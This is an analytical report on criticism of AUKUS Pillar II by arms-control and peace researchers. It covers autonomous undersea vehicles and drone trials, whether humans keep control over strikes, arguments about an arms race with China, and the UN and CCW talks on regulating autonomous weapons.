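# Arms-control and peace-research criticism of AUKUS Pillar II and autonomous weapons

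## What AUKUS Pillar II is building and who objects to it

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, announced in September 2021. Under its first part, Pillar I, Australia is acquiring conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. The second part, Pillar II, is a programme to develop and share other advanced military technology. The Australian Department of Defence lists its fields as quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and artificial intelligence, and hypersonic weapons and defences against them.

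Arms-control scholars, peace researchers and campaigners against autonomous weapons object that Pillar II feeds an arms race with China, weakens efforts to regulate autonomous weapons, and makes escalation by accident or misreading more likely. The strength of these objections depends partly on what the three governments are building and partly on how much of the decision to attack they mean to leave to software. The governments have published a good deal about what they are building but rather little about the role they intend software to have in that decision.

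### From the drone swarm to the undersea vehicles

The partners first showed their joint AI work in April 2023 at Upavon airfield in Wiltshire, England. Breaking Defense (2023), citing the UK defence ministry, reported that Australian, British and American drones and ground vehicles operated as a swarm and detected and tracked military targets. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory led the trial, which involved more than 70 military and civilian staff and contractors. The equipment included the Viking, an uncrewed ground vehicle, and several armoured vehicles, among them a Challenger 2 tank (Savage, *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI trial*).

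Engineers retrained the AI models while the aircraft were in flight, and the three countries swapped models so that one country's drones could run another's recognition software. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) counted both as world firsts and described the flight as an intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance mission.

A later trial in the same series, part of the annual US-hosted exercise Project Convergence, went beyond surveillance. Several drones from each country shared the same airspace. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, from August 2024, describes aircraft that allow "a human operator to locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground". Officials said the AI cut the time it takes to identify an enemy target.

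At sea, the partners work through Maritime Big Play, a series of exercises that began in 2024, according to the Australian website EX2. The aim is interoperability, meaning that each force can use the others' systems, data and procedures. In August 2025 the Royal Navy controlled Excalibur, a British uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV), in UK waters from an operating centre in Australia more than 10,000 miles from the vehicle's home port, according to Naval Today's *UK's first uncrewed submarine delivered* (2026). UUVs are steered remotely by a person or by their own software. Commodore Marcus Rose, quoted by the Royal Navy (2025), called the exercise a big step towards operating such vehicles interchangeably with Australia. Japan took part separately, working on underwater acoustic communication.

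The series began to include weapons soon afterwards. In an exercise on Australia's east coast that began in late 2025, more than 200 participants tested about 30 systems. One was the OWL-B, a drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that it struck a target at range. The participants also used Speartooth, a large Australian UUV, to test new payloads (the equipment a vehicle carries for its task, such as a sensor, jammer or weapon). The Royal Navy (2026) announced work on anti-submarine warfare, maritime strike and seabed warfare for the rest of 2026. Australia and the United States tested some of the seabed systems off Hawaii in July, in scenarios that the Australian Department of Defence (2026) described as protecting critical undersea infrastructure.

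By then Pillar II had its first signature project, meaning one that the three defence ministers choose for joint delivery. In Singapore on 30 May 2026, they announced that it would provide payloads and "enabling systems" for the partners' UUVs, with delivery starting in 2027. Richard Marles, the Australian defence minister, said the three countries were "putting real money" into Pillar II, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026). The money goes more to the payloads and making them work across the three navies than to the hulls. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) says the aim is to meet "near-term warfighting objectives".

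The Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026) lists purposes for the project that include guarding seabed infrastructure, surveillance, logistics, mine clearance, electronic warfare, strike, and combat against ships and submarines. The project is therefore both a cable-protection scheme and a strike programme. The UK defence ministry confirmed, as Naval Technology reported, that the payloads include weapons systems as well as sensors and will fit the UUV fleets of all three countries.

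### The Excalibur launch and the October exercise

On 13 September 2026 Excalibur, an uncrewed undersea vessel 12 metres long and displacing 19 tonnes, launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a British test range in Scotland. MSubs, a Plymouth company, built the vessel, and the Royal Navy received it that January. In *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office called the launch a "live firing" and said it was the first time either country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the launch on the day he was due to address the UN General Assembly on AI.

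The US Navy described the trial more modestly, as a proof of concept with an exercise torpedo (Allison, 2026, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*). Engineers used it to prove the mechanical, electrical and software connections between an American weapon and a British vehicle. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said it validated a vision of "true interchangeability". The trial established that the weapon and the vehicle fit together, but it did not test whether software can find and attack a ship.

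Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) outlined a follow-on, Project CUTLASS, which will use the Dive-XL, an uncrewed underwater vehicle from the American company Anduril. The project's subjects include tactical employment and "command and control architectures", the arrangements for sending orders to a vehicle and receiving information from it. That suggests the partners had not yet settled how they would command such a weapon in combat when they fired one in September.

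In October the partners met again off Southern California and demonstrated both autonomous and crewed systems, according to *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026). Australia calls the exercise Maritime Big Play Pacific. On 19 October the Australian government disclosed for the first time that it was fitting payloads to the uncrewed craft Speartooth, Bluebottle and Ghost Shark. *Government unveils AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads* (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026) lists supply caches, uncrewed aircraft and sea mines as examples of these payloads.

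Ghost Shark is the most important of the three craft for the argument over Pillar II. It is a large UUV that Anduril builds in New South Wales for the Royal Australian Navy. The fleet will cost A$1.7 billion, part of the as much as A$5.8 billion Australia plans to spend on autonomous and uncrewed undersea warfare over the decade. Australia is buying the vehicle through its own defence budget, while the Pillar II work consists of payloads and joint exercises. Criticism of Ghost Shark is therefore not necessarily criticism of Pillar II, though the two overlap more with each payload the partners develop together.

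### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action. UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while campaigners often prefer "killer robots". In *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the Australian campaign group SafeGround defines these weapons in terms of the operator, saying a person would not have to determine where, when or against what the weapon applies force.

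Officials use the word "autonomous" more loosely, for at least three arrangements that differ in how much a person decides. In remote operation, a person steers the vehicle and gives the important commands, including any command to fire. In automated target recognition, software searches the sensor data and marks what looks like a tank or a submarine, and a person decides what to do about it. In autonomous attack, software both picks the target and sets off the weapon.

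How well a vehicle navigates is a separate question from whether it is an autonomous weapon. A submersible may find its own way for weeks while a person makes every decision to use force. A sea mine can meet the definition without moving. A modern one lies on the seabed until its sensors register a ship of the right kind, then explodes without anyone having chosen that particular ship.

Campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand a use of force and be able to direct or stop it. They argue that having a person approve an attack is not enough if that person has no time to check what the software has marked or cannot tell why it was marked. SafeGround would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that no one can meaningfully control. Its tests for control are whether operators can limit where and for how long the weapon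 functions, and whether they can predict and understand what will trigger an attack. Other autonomous weapons would still face rules on how people make decisions with them. SafeGround also cites a survey in which Australian officer cadets grew less willing to deploy alongside autonomous systems as human control decreased.

### Who selects the target

The 2023 swarm is the easiest case. Software detected and tracked targets, which is automated target recognition, and Australia described the mission as reconnaissance. Neither the Australian nor the British description mentions an attack, so nobody had to authorise force. It is unclear how far people checked the software's detections. Human control is a more pressing question in the later trial at Project Convergence, because that trial involved destroying targets. The UK government attributed their destruction to a human operator, but did not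 explain how many targets the operator handled at once or how long the operator had to reject a mistaken one. Under the campaigners' definition, whether the control was meaningful depends on those details.

Much less is public about Excalibur. Naval Today, drawing on official statements, reported no target and did not identify who gave the order to launch. Caudle called Excalibur an "autonomous underwater vehicle", but that describes the craft, not who decided to fire. The Royal Navy had shown a year earlier that it could control Excalibur from the other side of the world, so it could plausibly have commanded the Scottish trial remotely, though this is only an inference.

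The Mk 48 torpedo can home on a target with its own sonar. Governments have not usually considered it an autonomous weapon when a crewed submarine fires it, because the crew chooses the target first and can keep guiding the torpedo through a wire. On an uncrewed submarine, either someone ashore must choose the target, over whatever communication link the vehicle can keep while submerged, or software must choose it. The partners have not publicly explained which they intend.

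Ghost Shark has the widest gap between what it is meant to do and what has been explained publicly. Pat Conroy, the Australian minister for defence industry, described it as capable of "complex missions operating far from our shores", and the payload examples include a weapon. Australian Defence Magazine's account of the October disclosure contains nothing on who would authorise force. If a Ghost Shark lays mines, a person may well order the minelaying, choose the area and set the conditions for detonation, but each mine will then detonate on its own when those conditions are met. Whether that amounts to meaningful human control depends on how tight those limits are. This does not show that Australia is building an autonomous attack submarine, but an outsider cannot rule one out from the published material.

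### The partners' rules on human control

The UK government promised in 2024 that AUKUS would ensure "context-appropriate meaningful human control" in its joint AI work. The term "context-appropriate" allows the partners to require different degrees of control in different settings, from a person approving every shot to a person only setting the area and hours in which a weapon may act.

Britain's national policy, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, similarly requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Burnham has since used stronger language. In the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from 30 November, he called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The principle covers AI in general and does not specify what an operator must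 do before a weapon fires.

The American rule, Pentagon directive 3000.09, requires in its January 2023 version designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. "Judgment" is looser than "control", since a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to send a weapon out and then have no way to stop it. The 2023 text predates the present administration and the signature project.

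Australia has relied on what its 2019 paper for the UN talks in Geneva called a "system of control". Legal review, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures each constrain a weapon at a different stage of its life, so control does not depend entirely on a single human decision at the moment of attack. SafeGround objected in 2025 that Australian defence policy still set no clear limits on autonomy and did not require meaningful human control.

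These rules can coexist in an alliance as long as each country fires its own weapons from its own vehicles. Interchangeable payloads make that harder, because an American torpedo on a British vehicle may fall under two sets of rules. When the ministers announced the signature project, they listed strike among its purposes but set out no common rule on who must authorise strikes.

### The critics

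The largest body of opponents is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in 2012 that has more than 240 member organisations across 70 countries. Its founders include Human Rights Watch, based in New York, and Article 36, a British group that works on the law and policy of weapons. The coalition campaigns against autonomous weapons wherever governments build them. SafeGround coordinates the Australian campaign. Its 2025 briefing names Ghost Shark and an uncrewed aircraft called Ghost Bat but does not mention AUKUS.

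Other Australian members, whose concerns differ, include Digital Rights Watch, the Medical Association for Prevention of War, Pax Christi Australia, two Quaker meetings and the Independent and Peaceful Australia Network, which opposes AUKUS as a whole. Pacific Elders' Voice, a group of former Pacific leaders, has criticised AUKUS mainly over nuclear-powered submarines, which belong to Pillar I.

Jeremy Moses and Sian Troath, who have worked together on autonomous weapons at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, address Pillar II by name. New Zealand's government has considered joining it, so the question is a practical one there. Two peace-research institutes, Project Ploughshares in Canada and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), publish mainly general research on military AI. A SIPRI finding about autonomy and escalation may well apply to a torpedo-carrying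 UUV, but SIPRI has not itself applied it to AUKUS.

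## The argument that Pillar II feeds an arms race with China

The argument starts from what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. If Australia puts sensors on the seabed to protect its cables, Chinese officers may reasonably worry that the same sensors can follow Chinese submarines, and may order quieter submarines or weapons to destroy the sensors. When each side keeps responding to the other in this way, the result is an arms race. Two countries are in an arms race only if each is arming faster than it normally would because of what the other does.

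Pillar II feeds an arms race in this sense only if it adds military capability aimed at China, China sees that capability as a threat, and China then builds more weapons, or builds them sooner, than it would have done anyway. The critics add that both sides end up less safe. They can show fairly easily that Pillar II is aimed at China and that Beijing dislikes it, but they have mostly asserted, without demonstrating, that China is building more because of it, which is much harder to show.

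### What the critics have said

"The worry about arms racing in relation to autonomous weapons technologies is real," Jeremy Moses told the broadcaster RNZ in September 2023 (*New Zealand faces dilemma over AUKUS 'replicator' drone swarm plans*, 2023). Moses said China, the United States and Australia were all pursuing these technologies "quite relentlessly", and that Australia's heavy investment was the biggest concern for New Zealand. The article covered both Pillar II and Replicator, a separate American drone programme. Moses described a race already under way, and did not say that Pillar II had started it or that China had sped up in response.

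The Pacific Network on Globalisation, a regional advocacy group, went further that November. Its *AUKUS, the Indo-Pacific and a Destabilised Regional Security* (2023) describes Pillar II and related American and Australian work on underwater robotics, autonomous weapons and hypersonic missiles as an "indisputable arms race with China". The group argued that binding international agreements cover these technologies less fully than nuclear submarines, so the technologies can spread with little outside scrutiny. It also argued that military deterrence makes conflict more likely. In support, it quoted Noam Chomsky and Nathan J. Robinson, who in effect described the security dilemma when they wrote that China does not see alliances, precision weapons and naval patrols near its coast as merely defensive. However, the passage on Pillar II cites no Chinese weapon or decision, so "indisputable" is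 too strong.

In *Peace Under-Sea Siege*, a policy brief for the feminist network DAWN, Naidu and Penjueli (2026) called AUKUS the central political structure behind the militarisation of AI in the Pacific. They warned that Australia's posture towards China was driving the region into "a dangerous new arms race". They cited A$15 billion for uncrewed and autonomous systems in Australia's 2026 defence strategy, and A$4.3 billion for an agency that speeds new technology into service. These are national budget lines, so they are better evidence of how fast Australia is arming than of what Pillar II adds.

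The countermeasures by China that Naidu and Penjueli also discuss include a 2022 security pact with Solomon Islands, naval drills near Australia and New Zealand in February 2025, and a submarine-launched missile that came down near Tuvalu in July 2026. China tested the missile within hours of Australia and Fiji signing a defence treaty. None of these examples is a response to a Pillar II technology.

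*Killing by Algorithm*, a 2023 Declassified Australia article by Matilda Byrne, who coordinates the Australian branch of Stop Killer Robots, describes a network of companies, universities and government funds involved in building autonomous weapons. Trusted Autonomous Systems, a Brisbane research centre, received an initial A$50 million from the government. The University of Melbourne runs a laboratory with the American arms company Lockheed Martin. DefendTex, an Australian firm that supplied 300 small attack drones to Ukraine, was also developing swarms. Byrne expected AUKUS to deepen this cooperation, and noted that students often cannot tell what their research will be used for.

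Byrne's article is relevant here because firms and laboratories that come to depend on contracts for autonomous systems have an interest in more of them, whatever China does. Byrne did not argue that China was arming in response to Pillar II.

In July 2024, Manoj Harjani, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned about the possible expansion of Pillar II to other countries, such as Japan and South Korea. Harjani argued that a growing group of American allies with compatible weapons could upset the region's security calculations and lead to "an escalating spiral of defence spending by other countries". The warning concerned the whole region, not only China.

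### A worked example

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist and pacifist, described arms races with a pair of equations in the first half of the twentieth century. The critics quoted above do not use them, and the numbers here are arbitrary, but the equations help to show what the two sides disagree about. If x is one side's level of arms and y is its rival's:

dx/dt = a₁y − m₁x + g₁

dy/dt = a₂x − m₂y + g₂

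The left-hand term of each equation is the rate at which one side's arsenal grows. The term a is how strongly a side reacts to its rival's weapons, and m is how strongly the cost of its own weapons holds it back. The term g covers every reason to arm that does not depend on the rival's arsenal, such as ambition, old grievances or an industry looking for orders.

If a = 0.5, m = 1 and g = 1 on both sides, both arsenals settle at 2. If the first side then starts a programme that raises g₁ to 1.3, its arsenal settles at 2.4 and its rival's at 2.2. The rival ends up with 10% more weapons despite having no new motive of its own. The first side's arsenal grows by 0.4, more than the 0.3 the programme alone would add, because that side also reacts to its rival's extra weapons.

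If the rival does not react, so that a₂ = 0, its level settles at 1 whatever the first side does. The dispute over Pillar II is therefore about the size of China's response. The size of the programme matters too. With a₂ at its earlier value, if Pillar II raised g₁ only to 1.03, the rival's level would rise from 2 to 2.02, a change too small to detect in a real defence budget.

### Why secrecy can make it worse

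Military planners who cannot see what an opponent has tend to assume something close to the worst, because underestimating the opponent may lose a war, which is worse than wasting money by overestimating it. In the example above, suppose each side believes its rival has 60% more weapons than it really has. Each side's reaction to the rival's true arsenal rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and both settle at 5 instead of 2, although neither has become more hostile.

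Interchangeable payloads make this kind of error likely. The same undersea vehicle can carry a sensor on one voyage and mines on the next, and an observer who sees only the hull cannot tell which is aboard. A promise to use the vehicle to protect cables is hard to check for the same reason.

In September 2026, Digital Rights Watch's *Submission to AUKUS Inquiry* described the public material on Pillar II as "remarkably limited". The group was concerned with human rights, national sovereignty and the use of Australians' data, and did not make an arms-race argument. Its description is too harsh about equipment, but fairer about numbers and the rules for using force, which a Chinese planner would most want to know.

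Some supporters of Pillar II share the worry. In RUSI's *Implications of Advanced Capabilities Within the AUKUS Pact on Deterrence*, Sarah Tzinieris of King's College London noted that the partners had never formally stated their aim of containing China or properly defined what AUKUS is meant to deter. Tzinieris warned that others might misread deterrence as preparation for an attack. Harjani likewise urged the partners to explain their plans clearly.

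Disclosure would not necessarily calm anyone, since a detailed account of an effective weapon can also be alarming. China is also secretive. According to Naval News' *China Moves Two Super-Sized ‘XXL’ Uncrewed Submarines To South China Sea*, the Chinese navy hides two very large uncrewed submarines inside floating docks, and Beijing has not publicly revealed either.

### What Chinese officials have said

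Chinese officials have accused AUKUS of causing an arms race since its first weeks, when Wang Yi, then foreign minister, listed "a new round of arms race" among five harms it might do. Several later statements concern Pillar II. When the partners announced joint work on hypersonic weapons, a Pillar II field, in 2022, the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said this would "intensify the arms race", according to The Canberra Times' *China lashes out at AUKUS*. In April 2024 the partners said they were considering Japan for Pillar II projects. The Chinese embassy in London replied that such moves would "exacerbate arms race in the Asia-Pacific", according to China Daily's *Chinese embassy urges US, UK and Australia to stop forming exclusionary blocs* (2024).

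A month later Wang Xiaolong, China's ambassador to New Zealand, gave a different account, saying in a speech that the "sole purpose" of the second pillar was to support nuclear-related military cooperation under the first (RNZ, *Joining AUKUS could be seen as 'taking sides'*, 2024). On this view, Pillar II is objectionable mainly because it ties more countries to the submarine deal. Other Chinese officials have criticised the two pillars together. TRT World quoted Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, objecting to cooperation on "nuclear submarines and other cutting-edge military technologies".

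These statements show that Beijing opposes Pillar II, but they are weak evidence of what its military planners think. China gains diplomatically by blaming AUKUS for an arms race, whether or not AUKUS affects Chinese military plans. None of the statements names a weapon that China is building because of Pillar II.

There is better evidence that the fear is genuine. In The China Project's *Why China is genuinely worried about AUKUS*, Tuvia Gering surveyed Chinese scholars and retired officers and concluded that "the threat perception in China is real". Several of them saw AUKUS as preparation for a conflict over Taiwan or the South China Sea. But they mostly discussed containment, nuclear proliferation, and the range and missiles of Australia's future submarines, and said little about drones or AI.

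In November 2026, two months after a British uncrewed vessel launched an American torpedo, Chinese commentary still focused on the submarines. In China Military Online's *With US, UK deploying nuclear submarines to Australia, how far is Asia-Pacific* (2026), Li Yue predicted that AUKUS would "inevitably trigger a regional arms race" in which Australia's neighbours, particularly Japan, would seek their own nuclear-powered submarines. The article does not mention Pillar II.

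### What China was already building

China's work on uncrewed weapons is much older than AUKUS. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) dates China's development of uncrewed platforms to the 1960s. Harbin Engineering University began its "Smart Water" series of autonomous underwater vehicles in 1991, according to CSET's *Leviathan Wakes*, and the series now has five variants.

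In 2019 China unveiled its navy's first large underwater drone, the 5-metre HSU001. In *Chinese XLUUVs*, Sutton judged that China was then clearly behind the leading Western navies, but that six years later no other country was working on undersea autonomy at a comparable scale or speed. Naval News' *What The World Is About To Learn About China's Extra-Large Underwater Drones* reported that at least two new types of extra-large vehicle appeared in rehearsals for a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. The two hidden submarines are larger still, at more than 40 metres, over three times the length of Britain's Excalibur.

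Most of this growth came after the three governments announced AUKUS in September 2021, which fits the critics' argument but also fits other explanations. Naval News had been following the Chinese programme since 2022, and vehicles of this size take years to design, so the work had probably begun before the announcement. Pillar II also had very little hardware for China to respond to in those years.

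Chinese military writers have given other reasons for the build-up. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and finds that defence scholars saw AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with or overtake the United States. That motive is ambition, which in Richardson's terms belongs in g more than in a. Erickson (2026) describes China's navy as trying to make up for its undersea weaknesses, partly with seabed sensors and a rapidly growing stock of uncrewed vehicles. This looks more like a reaction to a rival, but the undersea lead China is trying to overcome is mainly American and decades old.

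In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that military AI had become an "irreversible trend" (Fudan University, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges*, 2026). A government that holds this view is unlikely to abandon its own programmes because the three AUKUS countries slow theirs.

### Pillar II or Replicator?

The clearest signs of Chinese reaction concern actions the United States took alone. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, said Replicator was meant to overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass: more ships, more missiles, more people", as Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. American commanders were also discussing "Hellscape", a concept for using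 large numbers of drones to defend Taiwan.

Easton's *Crossing a Hellscape* (2026) examined how Chinese sources reacted to both. Christopher Sharman, who directs the US Naval War College institute that published it, wrote in introducing it that both "appear to have struck a raw nerve in Beijing". CNA found a similar reaction in Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024, which showed an intent to speed up work on drone swarms, partly because the writers saw American advances in drones as a threat. In March 2026, the Chinese military's newspaper discussed winning "by quantity" with swarms, according to the Strategic Studies Institute.

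Hicks justified American drones by citing Chinese numbers, and Chinese writers have justified Chinese drones partly by citing American drones. This is reasonably good evidence that China and the United States are in an arms race in uncrewed weapons, but it does not show that Pillar II contributes much to the race.

The closest thing to a documented response to AUKUS itself concerns the submarines of Pillar I. Harjani wrote that China and Russia had been cooperating on nuclear-powered submarines in response to the pact. Lyle Goldstein's *A security dilemma?* (The Hill, 2023) reported a retired Chinese admiral's prediction that the navy's countermeasures would be "robust". A Shanghai strategist told Goldstein that China's naval build-up would "continue apace", which suggests that it would have happened without AUKUS. Goldstein also cited Chinese tests of robotic submarines as a sign that Beijing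 was trying to close the gap in undersea technology. No comparable link between a Chinese decision and Pillar II has emerged.

Critics can fairly answer that Chinese planners have to prepare for the forces they might face, which would probably be American and allied forces fighting together with interoperable weapons. If so, it makes little sense to try to match each Chinese response to a particular drone, because Pillar II makes the combined force more dangerous even if it adds few weapons of its own. This is plausible, but it would make Pillar II one of many contributors to the arms race, and probably a small one so far.

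### Deterrence and restraint

Supporters of Pillar II do not generally deny that there is a race. CSIS's *AUKUS Pillar Two* describes a strategic competition with China in which the race to develop and deploy new technologies will be decisive. Tzinieris cited a tracker that put China ahead in high-impact research on 19 of 23 critical technologies. On this view, the partners are trying to keep up, and stopping would only leave them weaker.

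They also argue that the weapons make war less likely. According to Tzinieris, deterrence depends on a state being able to respond forcefully, and on others believing that it would and knowing what would provoke it. Three countries that develop weapons together show that they are likely to act together. At the announcement of the undersea project in May, the British defence minister said it would help "to detect, to deter, and to deal with threats", according to the Australian Department of Defence's transcript.

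If deterrence works, both sides could own more weapons and still be safer, because neither would dare to attack. Richardson's equations cannot test this, because they model the size of arsenals, not the chance of war. Peter Layton, an Australian defence analyst, added in the 2023 RNZ report that drones in Ukraine seemed to be "making the defence work much, much better". Weapons that favour the defender ease the security dilemma, because a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbour. This would apply well to a vehicle that guards cables, but less well to the strike payloads in the same project or to the department's stated goal of "superiority in the maritime domain", which China could hardly regard as defensive. It is also hard to prove that deterrence has prevented a war, so supporters have much the same difficulty finding evidence as the critics do.

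The evidence on restraint favours the supporters more clearly. If China is arming mainly out of ambition, or in response to the United States as a whole, cancelling Pillar II would have little effect on China's decisions. This weakens the case for the three partners stopping on their own. It is a weaker objection to Byrne, who wants a treaty that binds every country that joins, and to Naidu and Penjueli, who ask Pacific governments to condemn both Chinese and American missile tests.

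### The complaint that Pillar II is too slow

Pillar II's own supporters complain that it has produced too little. In January, the United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) reported a growing view that it was a "solution in search of a problem" and that its agenda was too broad to produce the quick results its designers had promised. The centre thought this view overlooked real progress, such as aligned export controls and joint experiments, but most of its examples were preparations for delivering weapons. In December, after the partners had chosen their first signature project, Bryce Barros still warned in ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) that Pillar II "risks generating activity without consistently delivering operational capability".

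If its supporters are right that Pillar II is slow, it cannot have caused much of an arms race yet. Deliveries for the signature project begin only in 2027, when China will already have had its extra-large vehicles in the water for years. Governments arm against what they expect as well as what they see, so the announcements alone may have had some effect in Beijing, but Pillar II is a weak explanation for a Chinese build-up on this scale.

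That could change if the partners take their supporters' advice. The United States Studies Centre wants a Pillar II version of Replicator. It would field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems, starting with swarms, with the stated aim of offsetting China's advantage in numbers. Chinese planners would then face a large allied drone force. The reactions that Easton and CNA traced to American programmes are a reasonable guide to how China might respond.

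## The argument that Pillar II weakens efforts to regulate autonomous weapons

Pillar II may be too small and too slow to have changed what China builds, but it could still affect the law on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed rules for these weapons for more than a decade. The three partners take part in those talks while developing equipment that the rules might cover, and critics argue that this gives the three a shared reason to keep the rules loose.

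### How the talks work

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. The treaty is a framework, and the rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, are in five separate protocols, the most recent adopted in 2003. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

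The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. A government that dislikes a subject can avoid debating it by objecting to the rules of procedure or to the presence of observers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes several meetings that stalled this way. The annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes.

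A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be legally binding or only guidelines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so diplomats call it the rolling text. It had two tiers, with prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and regulations for the rest. ThePrint reported that in March 2026 the text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that find and attack targets without human intervention.

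The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, in den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system and a requirement for control and human judgment. Brazil complained that the text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and that the language on prohibitions was weaker. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental changes at the last minute. Løvold identifies the American and Russian delegations as the ones pushing to weaken the text.

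### How Pillar II might weaken the rules

Critics argue that if the AUKUS partners are building weapons that a treaty might restrict, each has something to lose from a strict one. Joint development gives them a shared interest in avoiding restrictions, because a rule that stopped Britain from using a payload would also make the payload less valuable to Australia and the United States. The partners are influential in Geneva and New York, so their reluctance affects the text under negotiation. Governments that hope to join Pillar II may also tone down their support for a treaty to avoid embarrassing their future partners.

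The first step is plausible, though less obvious than it looks. A treaty could cover sea mines and strike payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles. But the rolling text's phrase "context appropriate" control is close to the AUKUS promise of "context-appropriate meaningful human control", so a treaty written in those terms might leave most of Pillar II unrestricted. The requirements whose absence Brazil regretted would probably have been harder to meet, because it is difficult to guarantee the predictability of software that engineers retrain during a mission, as they did in the 2023 swarm trial.

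Sian Troath's research concerns an earlier stage, before diplomats see a draft. Troath finds that talk of "trusted" and ethical autonomous systems, as in the name of the Brisbane research centre Trusted Autonomous Systems, supports their development. Once officials and engineers are discussing how to make a weapon trustworthy, they have largely stopped discussing whether to build it. This persuasively explains how a defence ministry becomes comfortable with a technology, but it does not establish that the ministry then argues for weaker law. That would require evidence of what the governments have done in the talks.

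### Joint proposals and votes

The three AUKUS partners have worked together on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In March 2022 they proposed principles and good practices with Canada, Japan and South Korea. A year later the six countries put forward draft articles, and Poland joined them afterwards. The articles would prohibit, for example, autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or designed to attack civilians. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already forbids such weapons, so the draft would have clarified existing law more than it added to it.

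This is the best evidence of a common position. However, more than half of the sponsors in 2023 were outside AUKUS, and all seven were linked by alliances with the United States. Japan, Canada and South Korea later became candidates for Pillar II, so a critic could see the sponsors as a wider group associated with the programme. But these three had taken this position before the AUKUS partners publicly considered them as members, so it is hard to argue that the prospect of membership led them to it.

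Australia's reluctance also predates AUKUS. In the expert group in August 2018, three years before the partnership, Australia opposed moving to treaty negotiations, as did Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Pillar II may have given Australia a new reason to hold that view, but it cannot have been the original reason.

The UN General Assembly in New York decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

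| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

Britain and Australia voted for the first two resolutions and did not vote against the later ones. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the United States voted no in 2026, with Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American vote changed after a change of administration and as the resolutions began to ask for more. The 2024 text set up talks in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, while the 2026 text urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Either change could explain the American vote better than Pillar II, because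 Pillar II already existed when the United States was voting yes and the other two partners did not vote no.

SafeGround claims that Australia narrowed the 2024 resolution before voting for it. If so, the vote totals would not reflect Australia's influence on the wording.

A better test of support came in September 2025, when Brazil read a statement to the expert group on behalf of 42 countries, calling the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. New Zealand joined the statement, but Australia and Britain did not. By September 2026 the statement had 47 supporters, and Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks, counted 76 states that had backed negotiations on the text in some form. These included 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

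The British group Article 36 criticised Britain's silence in 2025. By March 2026 Britain was speaking in the expert group, where Automated Decision Research recorded five or more contributions each from Britain and Australia and ten or more from the United States. Britain was still cautious in September 2026, when its delegate wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve consensus, but did not call for negotiations or binding rules.

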